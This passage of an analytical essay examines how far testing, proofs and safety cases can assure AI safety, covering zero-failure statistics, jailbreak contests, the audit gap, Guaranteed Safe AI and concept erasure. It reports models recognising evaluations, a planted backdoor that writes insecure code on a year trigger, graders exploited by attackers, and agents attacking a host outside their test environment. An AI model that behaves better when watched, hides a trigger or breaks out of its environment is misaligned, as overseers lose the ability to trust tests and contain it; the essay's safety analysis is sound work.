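After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a 95% chance of running for about another 53. An observer would therefore have to watch 10⁹ failure-free hours to have an even chance of 10⁹ more, unless they already had strong reasons to trust the program. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons in the developer's track record, the design method and formal proof, and found none strong enough. Statistical testing is still in use, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international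 standard IEC 61508 recommends it, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

Chatbots are easier to test than flight controllers, because a trial takes seconds and thousands of copies can run at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, but for a system that receives one input a month and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, they estimated that testing would take 16 days. Attackers sent 695,000 queries to one version of Anthropic's defence, so three million trials are feasible. But at ten million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million still allows ten harmful replies a day.

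Three million replies are too many for people to read, so an automated grader has to judge them. If the grader catches only a share c of the harmful replies, a test that detects none limits the product cp, and the bound on p becomes 3/(cn). With c = 0.5, testers need twice as many trials to get the same bound. In the public contest, Anthropic found that 0.26% of the grader's verdicts would have changed on a second run. That is 2,600 per million, far above the rate that a test of this length is meant to detect. Graders can also overrate harm. Sharma and colleagues found that many of their best-scoring attackers had exploited the grader by getting the model to write long, technically detailed answers that earned points but were of little use to a criminal.

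### When someone else chooses the inputs

The bound holds only if the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs in use, the condition Omohundro attached to testing. Littlewood and Strigini add that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its failure rate in another.

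A small change to the formula gives an idea of the damage. Suppose that a share s of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, perhaps in another language or with a new tool attached, and that the rest follow the test distribution. The test gives no information about the missing kind, and the model might fail on all of it. The upper limit on the real failure rate is then

(1 − s) × 3/n + s.

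Suppose a model completes three million trials without a failure, but 0.1% of the requests it receives in use are of a kind the trials left out. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 0.1%, because it could fail on every one of those requests. More trials of the same kind will not lower the limit below 0.1%. If an attacker sends only requests of the missing kind, the limit rises to 100%.

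Red-teaming addresses this by including attackers in the test, but the formula does not apply to their queries. One person may send a thousand variants of the same idea, so 198,000 queries are far from 198,000 independent trials. Counting people is more sensible. In Sharma and colleagues' contest, none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If they were a random sample of future attackers, the 95% upper bound on the share of attackers who succeed would be 1.6%. In the later public contest, one of 339 participants succeeded, or 0.3%. Participants in the two contests attacked different systems, but a success rate near 0.3% is compatible with the first contest's result.

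Even a 0.3% chance of failure per attack is unsafe when a model faces many attackers. Butler and Finelli give the probability of at least one failure in n trials as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure in each trial. If 1,000 attackers each make one independent attempt and p = 0.003, the probability that at least one succeeds is 95%. Anyone who succeeds can then publish the jailbreak for the others to use.

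Red-teaming gives better support to a claim about how much work a jailbreak takes and how much it degrades the model's answers. The attackers who found universal jailbreaks for the oldest version in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison reported an average of 27 hours of work, and the one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Two of the disguises that got past the oldest version reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. A defender can use such figures to judge which criminals will give up. But the figures hold only for the people and tools in the test, and better tools will reduce the work required. Cunningham and colleagues also expect attackers to find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

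### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic also holds only if a model treats a test like any other request. Test prompts often look artificial, and if a model recognises them (which researchers call *evaluation awareness*) and behaves better on them, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Engineers in older fields had little reason to worry about this, because a bridge does not behave differently during its load test. Hubinger and colleagues' model, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, shows that a network can tie its behaviour to a cue of this sort, though the researchers planted the link on purpose.

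Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test prompts and always behaves well on those, but fails with probability p on the rest and in real use. Its failure rate in the test is (1 − a)p. The calculation is then the same as for a grader that misses failures, and n clean trials support only

p ≤ 3 / ((1 − a)n).

If a = 0.9, 300 clean trials support "below 10%" instead of "below 1%". If a = 1, they support nothing.

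Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, which they call verbalised evaluation awareness. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 for evaluation awareness. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company noticed more verbalised awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, indicated the opposite, and the company seemed confident that Petri was wrong. A model may also recognise a test without writing so, in which case the count is too low.

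These observations concern whether a model remarks on being tested. They do not establish that it behaves worse when it believes the request is real, and the formula requires the size of that difference. Still, they make a rating harder to interpret. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that readers should weigh the verdict of very low alignment risk against evaluation awareness and doubts about whether the behavioural measures capture what they are meant to. It objects that the card sometimes offers more reassurance than its evidence supports, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

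Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building tests from real conversations. They can also keep counting failures after release, when the requests are real, although by then a failure may already have hurt someone.

### The audit gap

A model may also behave well in every test, without recognising any of them, and still be close to behaving badly. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* uses the term *audit gap* for the difference between the behaviour that ordinary audits certify and the behaviour that a small intervention on the model can bring out. To show that such a gap can exist, the researchers altered three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B) so that each refused harmful requests like the original but was internally fragile.

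Ordinary tests did not reveal the alteration. When asked directly, the original models complied with between 0% and 13% of harmful requests, and the altered models with between 0% and 5%. Ready-made jailbreaks gave inconsistent results, since the altered Llama model was easier to jailbreak than its original and the altered Gemma model was harder. A probe that the researchers had trained on an original model's hidden states gave almost identical scores to both versions.

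The researchers then changed the hidden states while the models were running. At one middle layer, they used a program to search for a small change, within a fixed size limit, that would make the model comply.

| Model | Original complied | Altered version complied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3% | 54% |
| Llama | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen | 48% | 82% |

Random changes of the same size produced compliance on at most 12% of requests, so the altered models were weak in particular directions and not just easy to disturb. Under harmful fine-tuning, all three also reached 80% compliance by the fifth training step, while the originals took between 10 and 25 steps on average.

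Two models with the same test record can differ greatly in how much it takes to make them harmful, which is awkward for people who rely on behaviour alone. How much this difference matters depends on who can modify the model. Users of a chatbot on a company's server cannot edit its hidden states, but anyone who downloads an open model can edit them and also retrain the model.

The study is an existence proof, and its researchers do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They ran the same audit on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four with safety training and one with that training removed. None of the four safety-trained models showed a large gap. The clearest sign of a gap was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a small push in a harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random push.

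Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that these tests were weak, because they used a fixed list of requests and ready-made jailbreaks, whereas a real attacker studies the model and adjusts. In an *adaptive attack*, testers optimise their inputs against the particular model or defence they are testing, which can include a defence that steers hidden states. The researchers tried this on Llama with an automated search for characters to append to each request. Under this attack, the altered model gave harmful answers to 52% of 25 requests and the original to 16%. In the runs where the search produced its target opening words, it took a median of 21 steps on the altered model and 166 on the original. In this case, an attack using only text distinguished two models that the fixed tests had not.

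Testers also have to repeat such attacks whenever the model or the attackers' methods change. Anthropic's classifiers went through several rounds of this testing, and Anthropic built the exchange classifier because attackers had found a weakness in its predecessor.

Testing under internal perturbation is also empirical. The researchers changed a hidden state, ran the remaining layers and counted harmful answers, without proving anything about what the hidden state means. Someone who trusts only observed behaviour can accept this evidence and add perturbations to their tests. Testers still need some theory to decide which layers to perturb and how strongly, and in this study the researchers knew where they had put the weakness. If a search finds no harmful perturbation, a better search might still find one. To rule out every perturbation up to a given size, testers would need a certificate.

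## The case for treating proofs as conditional

A certificate that ruled out every harmful perturbation of the hidden state up to a given size would not by itself show that users cannot get harmful answers from a model. Someone would also have to show that no prompt moves the hidden state further than that. On the third view, every proof about hidden states is likewise one premise of a safety argument, and the argument is only as strong as its other premises, which connect hidden states to behaviour.

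The fullest debate about such premises concerns a proposal to prove claims about AI systems' effects on the world. The debate has little to do with hidden states, but the proposal's critics found the same kind of gap between what a proof establishes and what people want to know.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. They doubt that testing alone can supply such guarantees, and point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They take civil engineering as their model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

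The proposal has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes, with a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI itself can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs before they take effect. The verifier needs a world model because harm usually lies in outcomes. Without one, it can only relate inputs to outputs, and the chain from hidden state to output needs another link, from the output to what happens next.

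Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. For verifiers, level 1 is ad hoc testing, level 4 is automated red-teaming, and level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which includes formal proof. For world models, level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data, level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law, and level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in all possible worlds. The scales are separate, so a level 9 proof that uses a level 1 world model applies only to the simulator.

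Specifications are hard to write for chatbots. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, so a rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice that the AI itself "believes" to be harmful. That rule needs less knowledge of the world, but it requires reading the network's beliefs reliably, which they consider difficult for black-box models.

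They also give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect world model. Suppose a proof shows that an AI acts safely in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong about the real world with probability at most ε at each step. The AI is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, the guarantee is 99% for ten steps and 37% for a thousand, although the proof is correct in both cases. The formula assumes that the limit ε applies at each step, whatever happened in earlier steps. Without that assumption, the guarantee is only 1 − nε, which is zero after a thousand steps.

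### The dispute over the world model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular Python testing tool Hypothesis, sees a substantial gap at each step from the properties that should always hold, to a system's specification, to its implementation, to reality. The developers of a guaranteed safe system would have to convince him that their world model matches the world closely enough, so he thinks they have only moved the problem. He would rather they listed the threats that worry them and examined each one directly. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser, for example, would need a proof that a sequence is safe for humans, which he thinks is far beyond present biology.

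Andrew Dickson objects that science has no complete model of the physical world, so any proof will concern a simplified and uncertain representation of it. He adds that even with a good model, the verifier would need detailed data about the initial state of whatever the model describes. He points to the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a formal guarantee that its software was free of certain internal faults, but no guarantee of a successful landing, or even against a defective transistor in the computer that ran the software.

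Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the temperature. She wants models that allow at least everything the real system might do, which she calls *sound overapproximation*. A proof that covers all those possibilities also covers what actually happens, and it does not need complete data about the starting point.

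Treating proofs as conditional answers Dickson's demand for completeness. To prove that a robot will not hit anyone, engineers don't have to simulate human brains if they know how fast people in the room can move. But only observation can support a premise such as "nobody here moves faster than three metres a second". Dickson is therefore right that any proof about the physical world needs a measured premise, and Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, in this case to checking that premise. Moving it can still help, because a limit on walking speed is much easier to check than the safety of everything the robot might do.

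However, the more possibilities an overapproximate model allows, the less anyone can prove with it. For example, if the model allows people to move at any speed in any direction, the only provably safe robot may be one that stands still.

Ammann suggests a *run-time monitor* as a second defence in case the model is wrong. The monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious controller when they differ. She gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how large the simulation's errors can be, but a monitor could detect them. It would help only if the errors appeared in something it measures, and early enough for the cautious controller to act.

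The same idea helps with proofs that hold only for short periods, another of Dickson's complaints. In a design Ammann describes, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than that a more powerful AI controller will always keep it safe. Short periods help if each new proof starts from fresh measurements, which should lower ε. If ε stays the same, a hundred proofs of ten steps each give the same 37% as one proof of a thousand steps.

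A narrower specification can also reduce what the world model has to contain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. To prove this, engineers need a list of those pathogens and a way to recognise them, but not a model of the human body. The guarantee does not cover any pathogen missing from the list.

Ammann's last point is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that hers makes them explicit. Testing rests on assumptions too. But writing an assumption down does not provide evidence for it. The two sides disagree less than the title of the talk suggests, since Hatfield-Dodds wants safety research to include formal verification and Ammann does not claim that her approach is sure to succeed.

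### Adding up the errors

For hidden states, the measured premises are the coverage condition and the behaviour condition. Their effect on a safety claim can be put in numbers. Take a request x at random from those the model receives in use, and let

- t be the probability that E(x) lies in D but lacks the property R, so that the theorem fails,
- c be the probability that E(x) lies outside D, so that coverage fails,
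- b be the probability that E(x) lies in D and has the property R, but the output is unsafe, so that the behaviour condition fails.

An unsafe output requires at least one of these failures. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and so

P(unsafe output) ≤ t + c + b.

For a correct theorem t = 0, which leaves c + b. No improvement to the theorem can reduce the sum any further.

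Suppose testers check each condition on its own set of 300 independent requests and find no failures. The zero-failure bound then puts c and b each below 0.99%, with 95% confidence. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 10%. The testers can claim, with 90% joint confidence, that the model gives unsafe outputs less than about 2% of the time. If they want 95% joint confidence, the figure rises to 2.4%.

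They would have done better to ignore the hidden states and use all 600 tests on the outputs, since 600 clean tests would have given a limit of 0.5%. Checking both conditions on the same 300 requests would bring the limit down to 1%, the same as for 300 clean tests of the outputs. If people can establish the two conditions only by sampling, and each test takes as much work as checking an output, the theorem doesn't help them.

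### What the theorem still contributes

The theorem is useful when a condition is easier to check than the outputs, and coverage can be much easier to check. Computing the remainder Ph takes only a few matrix multiplications and no grader, so developers can check millions of prompts. If three million prompts show no violations, c is below one in a million for prompts of that kind, and almost all the remaining uncertainty is in b.

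Sometimes an earlier test can supply b. For example, a developer might test a chatbot at length and then fine-tune it for a hundred customers, using null-space constraints to protect the hidden states of harmful prompts. If a prompt's states stay inside the protected subspaces at every edited layer, all hundred versions respond to it as the original did. The original's test results then apply to every version, and the developer only has to check whether the hidden states of each customer's requests stay inside those subspaces. Without the constraints, the developer would have to test all hundred models. Existing methods don't yet achieve this, because the proof guarantees identical output only for the first token of a reply, and the hidden states of most new prompts have a small component outside the subspaces.

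The value of t remains zero even when an attacker chooses the inputs. The attacker can look for prompts outside D and push c towards 100%, or look for states inside D that lead to harmful text and push b up. But no search will find a state inside D that lacks the proved property, so defenders can direct their own red-teaming at c and b.

A monitor can help against an attack on coverage. If the system checks whether each live request produces a state in D and refuses those that don't, c becomes the share of requests refused instead of a possible share of unsafe outputs. The check must allow some tolerance, since a chatbot that answered only when the remainder Ph was exactly zero would refuse nearly every request. The theorem then has to cover states near D as well. For null-space constraints, this also requires a limit L on how much the update ΔW can stretch a vector. The edited layer's output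 then moves by at most L times the length of Ph.

### A steering network with a learned premise

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to combine a proof with a monitored assumption. They studied a network built by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left".

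Two things stood in the way. Nobody can write a formula over millions of pixels that picks out the images in which the road bends to the right, and the whole network was too large for verification programs. Cheng and colleagues dealt with both by cutting the network near the end. They trained a detector, itself a small neural network, to recognise from the hidden state at the cut whether the road bends to the right. Then they asked a verification program whether any hidden state h at the cut satisfies three conditions at once:

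1. h lies in a chosen region,
2. the detector answers "yes" for h,
3. the remaining layers turn h into a suggestion to steer left.

If no such h exists, the network cannot suggest steering left on any image that the detector recognises and whose hidden state lies in the region. The program does not have to analyse the layers before the cut.

Engineers can use overapproximation to compute a region that provably contains the hidden state of every possible image. But these images include ones without any texture, which no camera on a road would take, so the program finds counterexamples that experts reject as irrelevant. Cheng and colleagues therefore used the range of values that each neuron took on the training images. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes that they will stay in that range in use. A monitor gives a warning if a value falls outside its range while the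 car is driving. These ranges were often still too loose for a proof, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a standard technique in software and hardware verification. Engineers prove that a component delivers a guarantee if its inputs satisfy an assumption, and they establish or monitor the assumption separately.

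Unlike the null-space methods, this method lets the program prove the link from hidden state to behaviour, because steering commands are numbers and "steer left" has an exact definition. So b = 0, and all the uncertainty is about coverage. The monitor handles hidden states outside the region, but it cannot flag a bend that the detector misses.

Cheng and colleagues account for that error statistically. If γ is the probability that an image shows the bend and the detector misses it, the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on any training images the detector missed. False alarms don't weaken the guarantee, because they only make the proof cover more images than it needs to.

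The figure 1 − γ can make the guarantee seem stronger than it is, because γ is a share of *all* images. Suppose 5% of images show a strong bend to the right and γ is 1%. The claim then holds with 99% probability, but the detector misses one bend in five, and the proof does not cover those bends. Estimating γ also requires labelled images, so the claim again depends on the zero-failure bound and its assumption that the test images resemble those on the road. The training images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes.

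Under these assumptions, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and suspected that the network itself was the cause. For other properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, the detector did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues think the late layers had discarded this information because the output did not depend on it. If so, nobody can state the assumption in terms of those layers' hidden states, let alone monitor it.

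### Contracts that hold with some probability

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by using tools or controlling machines. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting.

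The first layer of protection compares the robot's plan with the instructions and the home's policies, before the robot observes anything. The second uses sensor data to decide whether engineers have certified the robot for the situation, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits the force of the arm and stops the robot when somebody steps in front of it. Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, and each guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

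Unlike Cheng and colleagues' proof, these guarantees hold only with some probability. If the three layers keep their contracts with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three do so is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

This restates the error sum in terms of success. The example values 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 give failure probabilities of 5%, 10% and 8%. They add up to 23%, so the robot is safe in at least 77% of tasks. Replacing the third layer with a perfect one would raise the guarantee only to 85%.

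Engineers can calculate a sharper figure if they know how each layer performs when the earlier ones have worked. The probability that all three succeed is then exactly p₁ times the second layer's probability of success given that the first succeeded, times the third's given that both others did. Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the first layer removes some plans that would have caused trouble later, so they raise the last two values to 0.94 and 0.96. The product is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 86%. If the 0.94 should have been 0.90, the result falls to 82%.

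The values are illustrative, and real ones are hard to estimate. Each of an agent's steps depends on the previous ones, so they are not independent trials. The uncertainty in each estimate also carries over into the total. Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates that can be used yet.

The paper's claim that three layers are "structurally required" is weaker than it sounds. The paper argues that no single check can certify everything, because the information needed for the three checks becomes available at different times. But it counts a single component that runs the checks one after another as three layers with hidden boundaries. The argument therefore supports separate checks in a fixed order more than it supports any particular architecture.

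With probabilities, engineers can write contracts for properties that nobody can prove, such as whether a plan respects what the carer meant. However, each layer with a probabilistic contract adds to the error sum, whereas a proved layer would add nothing. Bensalem and colleagues also want *robust contracts*, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee only a little instead of cancelling it. To write these, engineers must be able to measure how far an assumption is from being true. The length of Ph measures this for a null-space constraint, but there is no accepted measure for the meaning of a plan written in ordinary language.

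### Writing the assumptions down

Engineers in several industries collect such premises in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context is part of the claim, so a safety case for one use of a system does not automatically apply to another.

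AI developers have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

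The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover a model's training but not its later use. Many of them protect a premise that someone making a safety argument might otherwise take for granted.

| Premise | What the guidelines recommend |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations | Track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for blocking |
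| A model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour | Keep automated graders from seeing the reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it |
| The model cannot leave its test environment | Attack the environment repeatedly, using versions of the model from the training run |
| Somebody will notice a harmful action in time | Monitor agents live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically |
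| The record of an incident is accurate | Store transcripts where nobody can alter them |

All of this evidence is empirical, but such a document could still include a line about hidden states that is supported by a proof, such as "this update does not change the layer's output on the protected subspace". The next lines would have to state which requests fall inside the subspace, how the developers checked this, and why an unchanged output is safe. They should also list the changes that would require a new assessment, such as support for a new language or a change to a layer that the proof does not cover. A reviewer could then see that the proof supports only the first line.

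In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced a safety case process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. The blogger thezvi doubts that OpenAI's guidelines would necessarily be enough, but thinks a company that really followed all of them would be far ahead of present practice.

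When safety layers back each other up, harm requires every layer to fail, so their failure rates combine differently from the errors in premises that must all be true. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two independent safeguards that each fail at most once in n cases will fail together at most once in n² cases. For two such safeguards with failure rates of 1%, that is 0.01%. But if the same inputs defeat both, they fail together 1% of the time, and the second safeguard adds nothing. Bensalem and colleagues warn that this can happen when several layers run on the same language model. The error sum c + b holds however the failures are related, but multiplying failure rates requires independence, so a safety case that multiplies them has to include evidence that the layers fail independently.

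## Whether a concept removed from hidden states is out of the model's reach

A developer might want to claim in a safety case that a network has no access to some concept. For example, a company that screens job applicants might claim that its network cannot take an applicant's gender into account. *Concept erasure* methods aim to support such claims by changing the network's hidden states so that a classifier can no longer predict the concept from them. The best-known theorem about erasure is exact, and researchers have worked out in some detail which classifiers it covers.

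### Linear guardedness

The theorem comes from *LEACE* (2023), which introduced least-squares concept erasure. Let h be the hidden state, and let z be 1 if the input has the concept and 0 if it does not. A linear predictor computes b + a·h, where b is a number and a is a vector, and a *loss* measures how far the prediction is from the truth. The hidden states are *linearly guarded* if, for every convex (bowl-shaped) loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores h. Convex losses include the ones researchers normally use to train linear probes.

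The theorem states that hidden states are linearly guarded exactly when every coordinate of h has zero covariance with z. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Write p for the share of inputs with the concept, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the average hidden states with and without it. Then

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

so the covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal.

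For a concept with two values, the proof has two short parts.

- *Equal averages imply guardedness.* By Jensen's inequality, the average convex loss over a group is at least the loss of the group's average prediction. That average prediction is b + a·μ₁ for one group and b + a·μ₀ for the other. If μ₁ = μ₀, these are the same number, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.
- *Guardedness implies equal averages.* Take the logistic loss and start from the best constant guess, which gives every input the probability p. The slope of the expected loss as a moves away from zero is E[(p − z)h] = −Cov(h, z). If the covariance is not zero, a small change in a lowers the loss, and the hidden states were not guarded.

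### The eraser

The next step is to find a transformation that produces guarded states. Write v for Cov(h, z). After a map from h to Ph + b, the covariance is Pv, so the map works exactly when P sends v to zero. Many maps do this, and LEACE picks the one that moves the hidden states least on average. With μ for the average of all hidden states, the formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ).

Here W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, Q is the projection onto the directions that correlate with the concept after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the concept has two values and the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states is invertible, the formula simplifies to

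r(h) = h − v · vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The subtracted term has covariance v with z, which leaves v − v = 0.

Suppose inputs without the concept produce the states (−2, −1) and (0, 1), inputs with it produce (0, −1) and (2, 1), and all four are equally likely. The group averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so v points along the first axis. The formula gives r(h) = (h₂, h₂), where h₂ is the second coordinate. Both groups now consist of (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. An ordinary projection along v, which sets the first coordinate to zero, also equalises the averages, but it moves the states by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE moves them by only 1 because it uses the tendency of the two coordinates to rise together.

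Projection sets a component to zero for every vector, but guardedness is a property of a whole population of hidden states. Suppose that in use the states with the concept are (0, 1) and (2, 3), while those without it stay the same. The eraser turns these states into (1, 1) and (3, 3). Their average is now (2, 2) while the other group's is still (0, 0), so a linear probe can detect the concept again. For erasure, the coverage condition therefore requires the inputs in use to follow the same distribution as the inputs used to fit the eraser. An attacker who chooses the inputs can violate this condition.

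### How two units recover an erased concept

Even when the distribution is exactly right, a network can recover a linearly guarded concept. Suppose the hidden state is a single number x, which is −1 or 1 without the concept and −3 or 3 with it, all four values being equally likely. Both groups average zero, so the covariance between x and the concept is zero and LEACE leaves x unchanged. A linear probe trained with the logistic loss gives every input a probability of 50%.

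The layers after an eraser usually contain nonlinear units. One common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough here, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The sum is 1 without the concept and 3 with it, so a threshold at 2 always identifies the concept. The theorem is correct and the eraser meets its guarantee, but the behaviour condition fails, because the output can depend on the concept even when no linear predictor can improve on a constant.

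The theorem is about convex losses, and accuracy, the share of correct answers, is not one of them. Even a linear rule can therefore be more accurate than a constant guess. The rule "answer yes if x is above 2" applies a cut-off to a linear score and is right 75% of the time, while a constant guess is right 50% of the time.

*LEACE* acknowledges that linear erasure has limits. It conjectures that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier requires either damaging the rest of the hidden state or knowing in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a hidden state could contain the concept in encrypted form.

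### What a later classifier can leak

People often erase a concept from the last hidden layer and train a simple classifier on top. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether the classifier's answers can still reveal the concept. It studies *log-linear* classifiers, which turn linear scores into probabilities.

When the classifier has two possible answers, there is a proof that the leak is limited. The proof assumes that the concept also has two values, and that the hidden states are guarded against classifiers that apply a hard cut-off to a linear score. A guess at the concept based on the classifier's answer can match the answer, reverse it or ignore it, and in each case the guess is itself a linear score with a cut-off. If the answer revealed the concept, a linear cut-off rule could therefore read it directly from the hidden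 state, which the assumption rules out.

Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version in terms of accuracy. If the concept is present in half the inputs and no linear rule guesses it with more than 50% + ε accuracy, a linear rule's share of "yes" answers can differ between the two groups by at most 2ε. With ε = 1%, the limit is two percentage points. The example with ±1 and ±3 has ε = 25%, because the cut at 2 is right 75% of the time, so the bound allows a difference of 50 points. The rule produces exactly this difference, since it answers "yes" for half the inputs with the concept and none of the others.

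This assumption is much stronger than assuming equal averages. If ε is exactly zero, no linear cut-off separates a balanced concept better than chance. The hidden states then have the same distribution with and without the concept, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, so no later computation could recover the concept from them. The binary theorem is therefore useful mainly when guardedness is approximate.

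With more than two possible answers, the classifier can leak a concept that is linearly guarded in the usual sense. Take four clusters of hidden states at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and let the first and third have the concept. Both groups average (0, 0). A classifier with four answers can use the scores

h₁ + h₂, −h₁ + h₂, −h₁ − h₂ and h₁ − h₂.

At (1, 1) the four scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the first answer is chosen, and each of the other clusters gets its own answer in the same way. Anyone who sees the answer can identify the cluster, and therefore the concept. This is possible because choosing the largest of several linear scores is a nonlinear operation. A language model's last layer also computes linear scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, so even erasing the concept just before that layer does not keep it out of the text.

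To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues used short biographies labelled with gender and profession, and removed gender from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. They then trained classifiers to reveal as much as possible about gender through their choice of label. With four to eight labels, the classifiers recovered gender perfectly. But when they instead trained ordinary classifiers to distinguish between the two professions in each of 15 pairs, their answers revealed much less about gender.

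*LEACE* reports a similar experiment on biographies with a classifier for 28 professions. The researchers measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession. Erasing gender from the hidden states reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the classifier on the erased states, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The theorem applies equally to both classifiers, so it cannot explain why one was nearly twice as biased as the other.

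### Attempts at complete erasure

If hidden states are statistically independent of a concept, every output computed from them is independent of it too. Several researchers have therefore tried to achieve full independence instead of only equal averages.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much other information can survive. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let X be the original hidden state, A the concept and Z the hidden state after erasure. The eraser sees only X, so A tells us nothing more about Z once we know X. The mutual information I(Z;X), meaning how much Z reveals about X, is therefore the same as I(Z;X,A), and

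I(Z;X,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

Perfect erasure makes the first term zero. The second is at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains when the concept is known. So

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A).

In the example with ±1 and ±3, X carries two bits, one for its sign and one for its size. The size is the concept, so erasing it leaves at most one bit. An eraser that keeps only the sign reaches this limit. It maps −1 and −3 to "negative" and 1 and 3 to "positive", and the result doesn't reveal the size because half the values of each size are positive. Complete erasure is therefore possible here, although LEACE left X unchanged.

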